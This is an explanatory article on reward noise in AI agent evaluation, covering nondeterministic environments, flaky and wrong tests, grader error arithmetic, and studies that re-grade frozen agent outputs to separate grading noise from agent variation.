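# Nondeterministic environments and flaky rewards as measurement error in agent evaluation

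## What reward noise is and how it enters an agent's score

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts in steps. It runs commands, clicks on pages or calls other software, reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and usually report the share of tasks the agent passed. Several pieces of software produce that score, and if any of them behaves differently between runs, the score can change even when the agent does exactly the same thing. Reward noise is variation in the reward that comes from the environment or the grader rather than from the agent's choices. It is a form of measurement error, and much of the arithmetic that epidemiologists worked out for imperfect medical tests also applies to it.

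### The parts of an evaluation

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) expresses the score of one attempt as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the grader. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, the task is a bug report. The environment is a container, an isolated system that holds the project's code and the libraries it needs. The agent reads files and edits the code until it has finished its repair. The grader then runs a test suite on the changed code and passes the attempt only if every required test succeeds. Each problem also comes with a reference solution, or gold patch, a known-correct repair that an evaluator can run through the same tests to check whether it passes.

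Web tasks have the same parts. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interface for web benchmarks and illustrates it with a toy task. A setup step opens Google's home page and asks the agent for the year of Einstein's birth. After each action, a validation step checks the chat. Once the agent has written a message, the attempt ends, and the agent receives a reward if the message contains "1879". This task uses a live website. Benchmarks such as WebArena host their own copies of a shop or a discussion forum, and the evaluator restores a snapshot, a stored copy of the starting state, before the next agent begins. Otherwise one agent's edits to a user profile would still be there for the next agent.

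A run is one attempt by an agent at every task in a benchmark or, where the context makes it clear, at a single task. Pass@1 is the probability that the agent passes a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that most researchers estimate this probability from one pass-or-fail result per task. A reported improvement from 31% to 33% may therefore be due to chance alone.

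Reward noise has four main sources. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, for instance because its result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Time and memory limits can stop a correct program on a busy machine but not on an idle one. Live websites change their content, layout or default language between runs, and sometimes do not respond. Simulators, including the language models that play a customer in some benchmarks, draw random numbers that make one attempt harder than another.

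Some of this noise comes from errors in the infrastructure around the agent, such as a killed container or a dropped connection, that end a run or a task. Their effect on the score depends on how the evaluation handles them. Mustahsan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per query and recorded timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, reasoning that a deployed agent would fail there too. AgentLab, the experiment software that accompanies BrowserGym, relaunches failed tasks up to three times, so a dropped connection usually doesn't affect the score.

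### Agent variation, and why temperature 0 does not end it

Two runs also differ because the agent acts differently in each. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it normally draws one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how these draws affect an agent's later steps. The tokens form an action, the environment returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the model's next input. A few different tokens can make a customer-service agent escalate to a human instead of looking up an order, after which the two runs have little in common.

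The observation an agent receives depends on both its action and the state of the environment at that moment. Variation in the agent's behavior and variation in the environment are therefore hard to separate during an attempt, since a page that loads slowly may send the agent down another path. They can be separated cleanly only once the work is finished, when an evaluator can grade the same work again without any new action by the agent. If the verdict changes under this re-judging, the change must come from the grader or its surroundings.

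The word "flaky" can hide this distinction. In software engineering, a flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code, with no agent involved. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times and used "flaky" for the 16 of 32 scenario points that passed in some runs and failed in others. It attributes these changes mainly to the agent completing the task inconsistently.

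Evaluators often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to 0. The software then always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues expect this to remove most of the model's randomness, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* still measured variance between runs at temperature 0 and attributed it to inference engines and environments.

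The noise that comes from the inference engine is caused by rounding. Computers round after each addition of floating-point numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. Parallel hardware is not inherently erratic, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a graphics processor gives identical results every time it repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of summation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

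*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, using greedy decoding in five batch settings. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at token 58 from the output of the prompt run alone, while the outputs in the three larger batches matched it. The test shows that batch setting can change the output, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens.

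Evaluators who host their own models can suppress most of the nondeterminism in inference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found near-zero variance with 32-bit arithmetic across different processors and batch sizes, and LMSYS offers a deterministic mode whose results do not depend on the batch. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot control these settings. Even a perfectly repeatable model can score differently from one day to the next if the website it uses changes.

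### False fails and false passes

A grader can make two kinds of error. It can fail work that meets the task (a false fail), such as a correct repair whose tests ran out of memory, or pass work that doesn't (a false pass). In the Einstein example, an agent that answers "1880, not 1879" earns the reward through a false pass, because its answer contains the string "1879".

Suppose that an agent truly passes with probability *p*, that the grader fails good work with probability *b*, and that it passes bad work with probability *a*. The pass rate that the evaluator observes is then, on average,

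observed rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose an agent's true pass rate is *p* = 0.60, and the grader wrongly fails good attempts at a rate of *b* = 0.05 and wrongly passes bad ones at a rate of *a* = 0.01. Of 1,000 attempts, 600 are good, and the grader passes 570 of them and wrongly fails 30. The other 400 are bad, and it wrongly passes 4. The observed pass rate is therefore 0.574, which is 2.6 points too low. The direction of the error depends on the agent as well as the grader. With the same error rates, an agent whose true pass rate is below one in six scores too high, because it makes so many bad attempts that the wrong passes outnumber the wrong failures.

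Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies this formula to language models that grade other models' answers, and it holds equally for a test suite. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) arranges the terms differently, and in the present symbols its version reads

observed rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

If two agents face the same error rates, the constant *a* cancels when we subtract one score from the other, and the true gap is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Here that factor is 0.94, so a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.82. The smaller gap is harder to detect, but on average the agents stay in the same order as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, which is true of any grader that does better than guessing.

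Unequal rates are more dangerous. Let agent A truly pass 60% of attempts and agent B 57%, with a false-pass rate of 1% for both, and vary only the false-fail rates:

| False-fail rate for A | False-fail rate for B | Observed rate of A | Observed rate of B | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 57.40% | 54.58% | +2.82 points |
| 5% | 10% | 57.40% | 51.73% | +5.67 points |
| 9.7% | 5% | 54.58% | 54.58% | 0 |
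| 12% | 5% | 53.20% | 54.58% | −1.38 points |

So the measured gap between two agents can double, vanish or change sign even though neither agent has changed. Less than 5 points of extra false fails on the better agent is enough to hide a true difference of 3 points.

There are ordinary reasons why agents would face different rates. A slow agent runs into a time limit more often than a fast one. Epoch AI, an organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared companies that host open models, and for that comparison it scored any connection error that survived its retries as a failed answer. Several hosts lost points to rate limits, cut-off responses and timeouts, and the hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. An evaluator who applied that convention to a ranking would penalise new models for their hosts' teething troubles. (Epoch AI does not do so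 in its published scores, where it normally clears all errors before it reports a result.)

Error rates can differ between agents even when the grader grades every agent the same way. If the flaky tests are all in one software project's tasks, an agent that is strong on that project has more of its correct solutions run against those tests, so its overall false-fail rate is higher.

Fiedler measured a case in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two models, though on exam questions rather than agent tasks. On the biology part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two language-model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Fiedler estimated the factor 1 − *a* − *b* at 0.09 and 0.18 for the judges' verdicts on Gemma's answers, and at 0.38 and 0.53 for their verdicts on Qwen's. These judges are very poor graders, far worse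 than a working test suite, so the example shows how grading errors can reverse a ranking but not how large an effect to expect on a coding benchmark.

If an evaluator knows *a* and *b*, the formula can run backwards:

*p* = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, and it turns 0.574 back into 0.60. The division also magnifies any mistake in the error rates, especially when the denominator is small. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with one shared set of error rates, the estimated gap moved further from the truth, to −33.0 and −21.8 points. To correct a comparison, an evaluator has to check the error rates separately for each agent.

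### Independent, shared and lasting error

The effect of grader errors on an agent's score depends on how often they occur and whether errors in one run are related to errors in the next.

Independent error affects each run separately, as when a test depends on a race between two processes, so high and low results tend to cancel in an average. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on making programs faster, found that the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average between runs. The score over the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds, because much of the scatter on single tasks canceled out. Both ranges include variation in the agent's own behavior. Averaging more runs reduces the scatter further, and how many are worth doing depends on how large it is.

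With pass-or-fail verdicts, a flaky test that produces false fails at random adds scatter to the score and also shifts it downward. Averaging many runs removes the scatter but not the shift, so the average in the worked example settles at 57.4% instead of 60%.

An overloaded server or a website that is down for an afternoon shifts every run in that session in the same direction, so averaging those runs does not remove the error. Suppose that independent error has a standard deviation of 2 points per run and that the error shared by all runs on a given day also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of ten runs on one day then has a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for a single run, while one run on each of ten days reduces it to 0.9. An evaluator who looks only at the spread among the ten same-day runs will compute a standard error of about 0.6, which is too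 low because the shared error moves all ten scores together and does not add to their spread.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a result that may be of this type. In one campaign of repeated runs, a Claude Sonnet model's outcomes varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a second campaign, which used the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46.0%. At the first campaign's rate, a random draw of 50 tasks would have included about 13 unstable ones, but the second campaign had 23. Either those 50 tasks were an unusually unstable selection, or some condition shared by all runs within a campaign changed between the two. The counts alone are not enough to tell which.

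Lasting bias affects every run under the given conditions, so adding runs only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a severe case on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and the grader compares the final database with the one that the reference solution would produce. To make this comparison, the reward function reset the database and ran the reference solution on it, but never restored the agent's final state. Chen's own harness, the software that ran the evaluation, scored each episode a second time after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

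Over 4,320 episodes, the recorded success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the archived actions against a clean database. All 1,244 changed verdicts had been false passes, so about 83% of the episodes that should have failed had passed. Agents' scores fell by 24.0 to 33.6 points, enough to change the leading group. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nominally been first, 0.28 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus and within the margin of error, but after the replay it was 8.8 points behind. Every cell had already been run three times, and thirty runs would have had the same fault, so a stable score may be badly wrong. These results come from one author's preprint about a fault in one integration, and τ-bench's own runner avoids the error by reading the reward at the right moment, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are.

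A grader's consistent bias can leave the ranking of agents unchanged. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a second model family scored the same agents about 11.5 points higher than the original language-model grader but ranked them identically. Comparing an agent scored by one grader with an agent scored by the other would have shown a large difference that was not there. Noise appeared when the original grader was run a second time, and its two sets of grades agreed well but not perfectly, with a Scott's π of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

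Drift is a lasting change in the environment, such as a redesigned website, that makes verdicts from different dates differ. Scores from March and June may not be comparable, even if each is perfectly repeatable.

### Flaky tests and wrong tests

A test may also be consistently wrong. For example, a bug report might ask for a clearer error message, while the test accepts only the original developer's exact wording. An agent that writes an equally clear but differently worded message fails on every run, on any machine. This is a fault of validity, because the test measures something other than what the task asks for. Such faults may be common. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, are broken, some because their tests reject functionally correct work.

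In the error model, flaky tests and wrong tests both raise *b*, and they can't be told apart from an average score. Suppose a perfect agent scores 95% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The cause could be that every task has a test that fails correct work one time in twenty, or that 25 tasks have tests that always reject this agent's correct solutions. Judging the same solutions again would distinguish the two cases, because failures from flaky tests would fall on different tasks each time, while failures from wrong tests would recur on the same 25. Repetition helps with flaky tests, but someone has to read and repair a wrong test or drop the task.

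Running the reference solution against the tests is a weaker check than it seems. Repeated runs will eventually expose a flaky test, but the reference solution will always pass a test written to match its own wording. Somebody will find that fault only by examining correct work that took a different approach.

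## Measuring the noise by grading the same work again

Re-judging involves no new action by the agent, so it can measure reward noise separately from agent variation. It also takes little compute, since no model has to run. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* graded stored coding patches 11,574 times in 68.55 container-hours, or about 21 seconds per grading. By comparison, *Accelerate Bench* gives the agent eight hours for a single attempt at a task.

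### Freezing the work and splitting the variance

The evaluator first stores what each attempt produced, such as a patch, a program or a copy of the final database. The evaluator then grades every stored submission several times with the same tests and tolerances, using a fresh copy of the environment each time so that temporary files or cached downloads from one grading can't affect the next. Finally, the evaluator calculates the share of submissions whose verdict changed and the standard deviation of the whole benchmark score across gradings.

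For pass-or-fail verdicts, one number gives the other. Suppose the grader passes a certain submission with probability *q*. Two gradings of it disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. If *D* is the share of submissions on which two gradings disagree, and errors on different tasks are independent, then the score on *N* tasks has a standard deviation from grading alone of

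√(*D* / 2*N*).

With a disagreement rate of 2%, this is 0.45 percentage points for 500 tasks and 1.4 points for 50, so a rate that hardly matters on a large benchmark can matter on a small one.

An evaluator can learn little about any single submission by grading it a few times. If a test fails correct work one time in twenty, three gradings of a correct submission will include both passes and failures only about 14% of the time, and ten gradings will do so about 40% of the time. The average over hundreds of submissions is much more reliable.

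The evaluator then compares this variance with the variance between independent runs, in which the agent starts over each time. The comparison rests on the law of total variance, which *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses to separate two sources of luck in evolutionary searches for better agents. Applied to finished work *W* and its score *S*, the law reads

Var(*S*) = E[Var(*S* | *W*)] + Var(E[*S* | *W*]).

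Re-judging estimates the first term on the right, which is the average variance when the same work is graded again. The second term is the variance in how good the work is from run to run. If the evaluator grades each of several independent runs once, the variance of those grades estimates the left side, and subtracting the first term gives the second. The split between the two terms depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. *The Resolution Hypothesis* holds the product of one evolutionary search fixed and counts the agent's execution as evaluation noise, whereas re-judging holds the agent's output fixed, so only the grading counts as noise.

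Re-judging should not turn into retrying a failed grading until it passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving every repeat grading its own record, tied to the same version of the work, so that anyone can see how many attempts a pass required. It accepts a retry after an infrastructure error only if the record shows that the work and the grader were identical and the environment differed. It calls repeating a deterministic grader in the same way "score-shopping". With a noisy grader, keeping the best verdict inflates scores. A grader that passes bad work 1% of the time would pass it about 3% of the time if any pass out of three counted.

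### Controls with a known answer

Changed verdicts show that a grader is unstable, but they don't show which verdict was right. To check whether the grader is right, the evaluator needs submissions whose correct verdict is known in advance. The reference solution should pass every time, and an empty submission, in which the agent has changed nothing, should fail every time.

*GameEngineBench* (2026) tests coding agents on 110 tasks in a networked game engine. The reference solutions passed in all 220 executions over two grading runs, and regrading all 1,210 submissions from 11 agent configurations reproduced every verdict. Verdict noise is therefore avoidable for at least some kinds of task, even when the software under test is as complicated as a game engine.

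For a benchmark that measures speed, the equivalent of an empty submission is the original program. *Accelerate Bench* ran the unmodified program for each of its 32 tasks through the verifier once. Exact timing would have given a speedup of 1 for every task, but the measured speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. Fourteen were slightly above 1. Because the reward can't go below zero, timing errors could raise the score but not lower it, so a submission that did nothing scored 0.40% instead of 0. The bias is small here, but it would go unnoticed without this control.

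An empty submission is a weak test for false passes because almost any grader will reject it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran a harder test on the released grader of a data-collection task. It submitted the exact correct records and, separately, 2,345 invented rows with the right format and plausible values. Both submissions included the same run log, and both received the same total and the same marks on all six grading dimensions. Comparing them with the true records immediately showed which was fake. Re-judging alone would not have exposed this fault, so it is worth adding a few submissions that look right but are known to be wrong. *GameEngineBench* did this by grading deliberately broken copies of its reference solutions.

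### The same agent entered twice

Another control tests the whole comparison by entering one agent under two names. The evaluator runs both entries through the normal procedure and counts how often one is judged better than the other. The results include agent variation as well as reward noise, so they don't isolate the grader, but they show how large a difference the evaluation produces between identical agents.

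*SPRING-5* (2026) ran this kind of check on a method for rewriting tool documentation, scored by how efficiently agents work with the new text. By the usual convention, a ratio to the baseline below 0.90 counts as an improvement and one above 1.05 as harm. With one of its models, 11.9% of comparisons between byte-identical texts fell below 0.90 and 19.0% rose above 1.05, so nearly a third would have been counted as an improvement or harm.

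The way an evaluator collects such pairs can bias the noise estimate. *SPRING-5* first used cases in which a rewriting method had happened to leave the text unchanged. These took no extra work to collect, but they are not a random sample of comparisons, and the first analysis concluded from them that noise depended strongly on the model. *SPRING-5* now describes that estimator as biased. The new estimator pools repeated passes over the same tasks and compares two separate groups of those passes, regardless of what the rewriting method did. *SPRING-5* recommends measuring and reporting a benchmark's noise floor directly in this way.

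The same objection applies to a scheme in *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents run long series of experiments. The system estimates σ, the standard deviation of its metric when the same program runs again with another random seed. A candidate that beats the current best by more than 2σ replaces it, and one that beats it by less must do so again on a second seed. This is a sensible way to stop lucky results from accumulating, but the system estimates σ from these pairs of runs, which exist only for candidates whose first result was a small apparent improvement. Rerunning a few randomly chosen programs would give a safer estimate.

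*AgentLens* compared two sets of sessions by the same model, GLM-5.1, using a language model as the judge. The judge found almost no difference on four of five quality dimensions, with effects of 0.03 or less, but on the quality of the end result one set beat the other by 0.20. That is more than half the gap of 0.37 between Claude Opus 4.7 and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 on the same dimension. The difference remained when the judge saw the two sets in the opposite order, which suggests that the sessions themselves differed.

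Comparing two entries for the same model measures random error only if the entries match in every respect, including the host. GLM-5.1 appears twice on the *AgentLens* leaderboard with the same agent software. It scored 67.3 points when the developers hosted it themselves and 60.6 through the commercial service OpenRouter. Repeated runs of the self-hosted version had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The gap between the two entries is seven times that size, so chance between runs is unlikely to explain it.

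### Re-judging on Accelerate Bench

*Accelerate Bench* compared re-judging the same programs with running the agents again independently. Each of its 32 tasks gives an agent a working scientific program to speed up. A program with wrong output earns nothing, and a correct one earns the share of the original runtime it saves, so a program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5. Two agents, one built on GPT-6 Astra and the other on Hy4-Preview, attempted every task three times. The researchers took all 96 of Astra's final programs and the 77 of Hy4-Preview's that the verifier had processed by then, and judged each one twice more without changing it.

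| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen programs | 96 | 77 |
| Standard deviation of the score when re-judged | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation between three independent runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
| Typical (median) relative scatter of a program's speedup | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Programs whose correctness verdict changed | 3 | 7 |

The typical program's runtime was quite steady. If every program's runtime varied independently by 3%, the average over 32 tasks would move by about half a point at most. The larger figure of 1.45 must come mainly from a minority of erratic programs and from changed correctness verdicts. With only 32 tasks, a program worth 0.5 that passes once and then fails moves the overall score by 1.6 points.

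Ten correctness verdicts changed across the two agents. In seven cases the program's numerical output was within tolerance in one grading and outside it in the other, and in the other three the program failed to run in one of the two gradings. The tolerances had not changed, but on many tasks the verifier draws fresh private inputs each time so that agents can't tune a program to inputs they have seen. A program whose error is close to the tolerance can therefore pass on one set of inputs and fail on another.

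Whether to call this reward noise depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how a program behaves on inputs of that kind in general, a single draw is a small sample and the scatter is sampling error. The agent's work is the same in both judgings, so the scatter still belongs in the error of the score. An evaluator who wants to know how much of it comes from the inputs can re-judge one batch with the inputs held fixed and another with new draws. The machine matters too, but the noise remained on the dedicated machine that produced the published scores. When the researchers judged the 64 programs from Astra's first two runs twice on that machine, timing alone produced a standard deviation of 1.4 points for one run and 1.6 for the other.

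For Astra, the share of the variance between runs that re-judging accounts for is

1.45² / 2.48² = 2.10 / 6.15 ≈ 0.34,

or about one third. The same sum for Hy4-Preview gives 2.46 / 19.54, or about one eighth, although its frozen set was incomplete. On these figures, an evaluator who removed all grading noise from Astra's score, by judging each program a great many times, would reduce the standard deviation of a single run from 2.48 to 2.01 points. That is worth having when judging is cheap, but most of the scatter would remain.

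The estimate of one third is weak evidence, because *Accelerate Bench* gives its 95% interval as 0.07 to 3.30. The upper end is impossible for a share, since one component of a variance can't exceed the whole. It arises because the study estimates the numerator and denominator separately, and the denominator rests on only three runs. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed scores, three runs with an observed standard deviation of 2.48 points are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.3 to 15.6. Grading could therefore produce nearly all the variation between runs or less than a tenth of it. Grading the same programs more times would not help much, because the missing information is about how the agent varies.

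The absolute size of the grading noise is better established than its share. The interval for Astra's 1.45 points runs from 0.70 to 2.04, and Hy4-Preview and the dedicated machine gave similar values. Noise of this size casts doubt on close results. In the published table, Astra leads Hy4-Preview by 2.0 points on one run each. Grading noise gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the agents' own variation adds to that.

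### Re-executing the Darwin Gödel Machine archive

The second large re-judging study looks at decisions as well as scores. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code and uses test verdicts from SWE-bench Verified to decide which versions to build on, so a false verdict can redirect the whole search. Its developers released an archive of 6,006 evaluations covering 245 agent versions and 200 tasks. The best version had passed 100 of the 200 tasks, which was the system's headline result.

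*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* regraded 1,929 of these archived evaluations, not counting a separate study of offline grading on SWE-bench Pro. They came from 15 agent versions, including the eight that had attempted the full task set. Each stored patch was tested six times in fresh containers without network access, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

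The researchers first had to confirm that they were grading the same code as the original system. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes an agent's changes to test files before it grades a patch, so applying the stored patches unfiltered would have produced different code. The researchers rebuilt that filter and checked the size and checksum of all 6,006 filtered patches against the archive. They also ran the archived test logs through the grading software again, which reproduced 5,999 of the 6,006 verdicts. Regrading a log can catch changes in the scoring rules, but it can't detect a flaky test because it doesn't rerun any tests.

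Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three runs with four processors, and both belonged to the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. The same two were the only ones whose majority verdict changed when processor time was scarce. If these evaluations are typical, grading noise contributes a standard deviation of about 0.13 points to a score on 200 tasks, roughly a tenth of the figure on *Accelerate Bench*. This makes the grader look somewhat more reliable than it is, because a flaky test can visibly change the verdict only on a patch that would otherwise pass, and the archive recorded only 769 of the 1,929 as passes. Dividing by 769 instead still gives an unstable share of about a quarter of one percent.

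Many more verdicts differed from the archive than differed from each other. In 23 evaluations, all six new runs agreed among themselves and contradicted the recorded verdict:

| Evaluations | Project | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Astropy | The benchmark's maintainers had since dropped a required test that the archived runs had not passed |
| 9 | Sphinx | The tests fetch an outside web address, which the isolated containers could not reach |
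| 7 | Django | Unknown |

When a coauthor repeated the whole exercise on a second machine, the seven Django patches failed in all 42 runs, after passing in all 42 on the first. The database errors matched the ones in the archive. An evaluator who re-judged on either machine alone would have gotten the same verdicts every time and concluded that there was no noise, although the verdicts depended entirely on which machine did the grading. Averaging within one session can't remove this shared error, and re-judging detects it only if the evaluator spreads the gradings over different machines and days.

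Software updates had an effect of similar size. A container starts from an image, which is a stored copy of the operating system, libraries and project code. The benchmark's maintainers had rebuilt their images by October 2026. Using the rebuilt images on the second machine changed 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts, or 0.83%. Eight of the changed verdicts were for Astropy patches that failed every time with the old images and passed every time with the new ones. The two sets of images contain different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but the study did not swap pytest alone, so it doesn't show whether pytest was the cause.

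None of this changed the two decisions the study was meant to check. The same version remained the best, and the full system still ranked ahead of its two reduced variants, whose best versions had passed 23 of 59 and 14 of 60 tasks.

That result offers limited reassurance because the scores were far apart. The best version had passed 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the right direction to reverse their order. Two unstable evaluations could not have done that, and in the worst case they narrowed the margin to 12. If the scores had been 100 and 99, a single wrong verdict could have produced a tie. The margins were known before the test began, and the study states that its result is not evidence about close decisions.

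The ranking of the variants also depended partly on luck. Seven well-placed changes would have reversed the top two, and there were 23 disagreements with the archive. But 22 of these were on versions of the full system, none were on the second-place variant, and those on the best version canceled out. Many of the system's intermediate decisions probably had smaller margins. For example, its released code requires an agent version to pass four of a first set of ten tasks before it moves on to more, so one false fail at that stage can end a line of development. The archive did not contain enough consistent information to replay those decisions.

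### How much the noise differs between graders

The share of verdicts that changed on regrading varied across these studies, so evaluators can't borrow a single figure from them. It was zero on *GameEngineBench*, about 0.1% in the Darwin Gödel Machine archive, and 3% and 9% for the two agents on *Accelerate Bench*. The differences make sense because ordinary software tests on fixed inputs mostly repeat exactly, while numerical programs close to the error tolerance can pass or fail depending on the new inputs used each time.

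Language models are less consistent graders. In tests connected with *Benchmark Factory*, up to one verdict in six changed when the same model graded the same work again. Yet repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores. Differences between tasks accounted for 65% to 73% of the variation, and the choice of grading model accounted for 11% to 24%. Total scores can therefore be stable even when many verdicts change, but evaluators who use single verdicts, for example to choose which attempts to inspect or which tasks to keep, should check how often those verdicts change.

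### Repeated runs that don't isolate the grader

Some published figures look like measurements of reward noise but come from running the agent again. *AgentLens* divided the variance of its quality index across five GLM-5.1 runs among the index's components. Formal verification (tests and other automatic checks) accounted for 60.5%, far more than any of the five dimensions scored by a language model. This doesn't show that the automatic checks were unreliable, because the agent's work may have differed between runs.

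The data don't support that conclusion, because the agent produced new work in every run and the quality of that work may have varied. The scoring scale also contributes to the variation. Formal verification is pass or fail on 32 scenario points and makes up one sixth of the index, so one changed verdict moves the index by 0.52 points, more than half of its standard deviation. Rerunning the checks on the 160 stored end states would show how much of the 60.5% comes from the checks.

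In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) report more variation. They tested agents on Web-Bench, which has 50 web projects in which each task builds on the one before. Their system gives an agent diagnostic feedback only after its first attempt fails, so they treated first attempts with and without the system as equivalent. With MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. With GLM-5, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

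These runs were not quite equivalent. An agent that fails a task twice must abandon the rest of the project, so when feedback helps it pass an early task, it reaches later tasks it would otherwise have missed and starts them with different code. Yang and colleagues describe a project in which passing one task this way let the agent attempt eight more. Some of the 11.5% may therefore be a real effect of the feedback. The projects in which the system was switched off give a cleaner comparison, and their results also varied widely. On one project, built with the web framework Next.js, the agent passed half of the tasks within two attempts in one run and none in the other.

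The stopping rule exaggerates any variation. If an agent fails the third of 20 tasks in one run and passes it in the next, up to 17 later verdicts may also change. The formula for independent errors therefore doesn't apply to a count of changed tasks on such a benchmark, and the 11.5% is not comparable with the 3% and 9% from *Accelerate Bench*.

### Noise that re-judging can't see

Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to events they found in their logs. Development servers took different lengths of time to start, so an agent sometimes got a refused connection and tried to repair a server that was only slow. Some commands hit a 60-second limit in one run and finished in another. Directory listings showed files in a different order, and the agent edited a different one first. Small differences in the model's output probably contributed too, since temperature 0 does not rule them out,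 but the logged events are noise from the environment.

Grading the same work again would miss failures caused by the environment. Suppose a shop's page fails to load in one attempt out of twenty, and the agent then gives up without placing the order. The grader finds no order in the database and correctly fails the attempt, however often the evaluator repeats the grading. The measured reward noise is therefore zero, and the variance split attributes the whole effect to the agent.

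So the variance found by re-judging is a lower limit on reward noise, and the remainder is an upper limit on agent variation. *Accelerate Bench* assigns the other two thirds of Astra's variance to the agent's search, but that search also depends on the environment. The agent times its candidate programs during the run and chooses between them, often after timing each only once. If the machine slowed down briefly, the agent could discard the faster of two similar programs, and re-judging would then accurately measure the slower one every time.

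Regrading also misses persistent infrastructure errors. Kimi K2.6 came last on the *AgentLens* leaderboard with 28.1 points, far below the next model. A review of its sessions traced the main problem to OpenRouter, where a fault in handling tool calls kept producing malformed arguments, and 20 of 21 written reviews reported such errors. Grading those sessions again would have confirmed the low score. The evidence of the fault was in the record of the run, which is a good reason to store the full log of actions, responses and time limits along with the finished work.

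To measure this kind of noise, an evaluator has to control the environment while the agent is working, for instance by injecting page failures at a known rate and comparing the scores with those from undisturbed runs. The agent has to attempt the tasks again in full, enough times to distinguish the effect of the disturbance from the agent's ordinary variation.

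## Finding and handling flaky tests

When a coding benchmark gives different verdicts on the same patch, the cause is often a flaky test. An evaluator can find many flaky tests by grading the reference solution repeatedly before running any agents. This check misses tests that fail rarely and tests that are flaky only for some solutions, so the evaluator also needs a rule for handling unstable verdicts.

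### How one test can fail a whole task

Each task in SWE-bench and its successors comes from a repair in a project's history. The repair's changes to ordinary code become the reference solution, and its changes to test files supply the tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, check whether an agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both, check whether the agent has broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test of both kinds. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated this scheme and collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python projects.

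When a patch must pass every test, small error rates add up. If a task requires 200 tests and each one independently fails correct work once in 2,000 runs, a correct patch fails about one grading in ten. A single test that fails correct work 5% of the time makes a correct patch fail one grading in twenty, even if the other 199 tests never fail and the flaky one checks code unrelated to the bug.

Flaky tests mostly produce false fails, because a patch that doesn't fix the bug will usually fail the fail-to-pass tests every time. But they can produce false passes if the builders ran each test only once on the old code and once on the repaired code. A test that randomly fails 5% of the time has a 4.75% chance of failing the first run and passing the second, and it would then be labeled fail-to-pass. If it is the only fail-to-pass test, an agent that changes nothing will pass about 95% of the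 time.

### What makes a test flaky

Some collections have no fixed order. A Python program that prints a set of names can list them differently each time it runs, so a test that compares the output with one fixed string passes only when the order matches.

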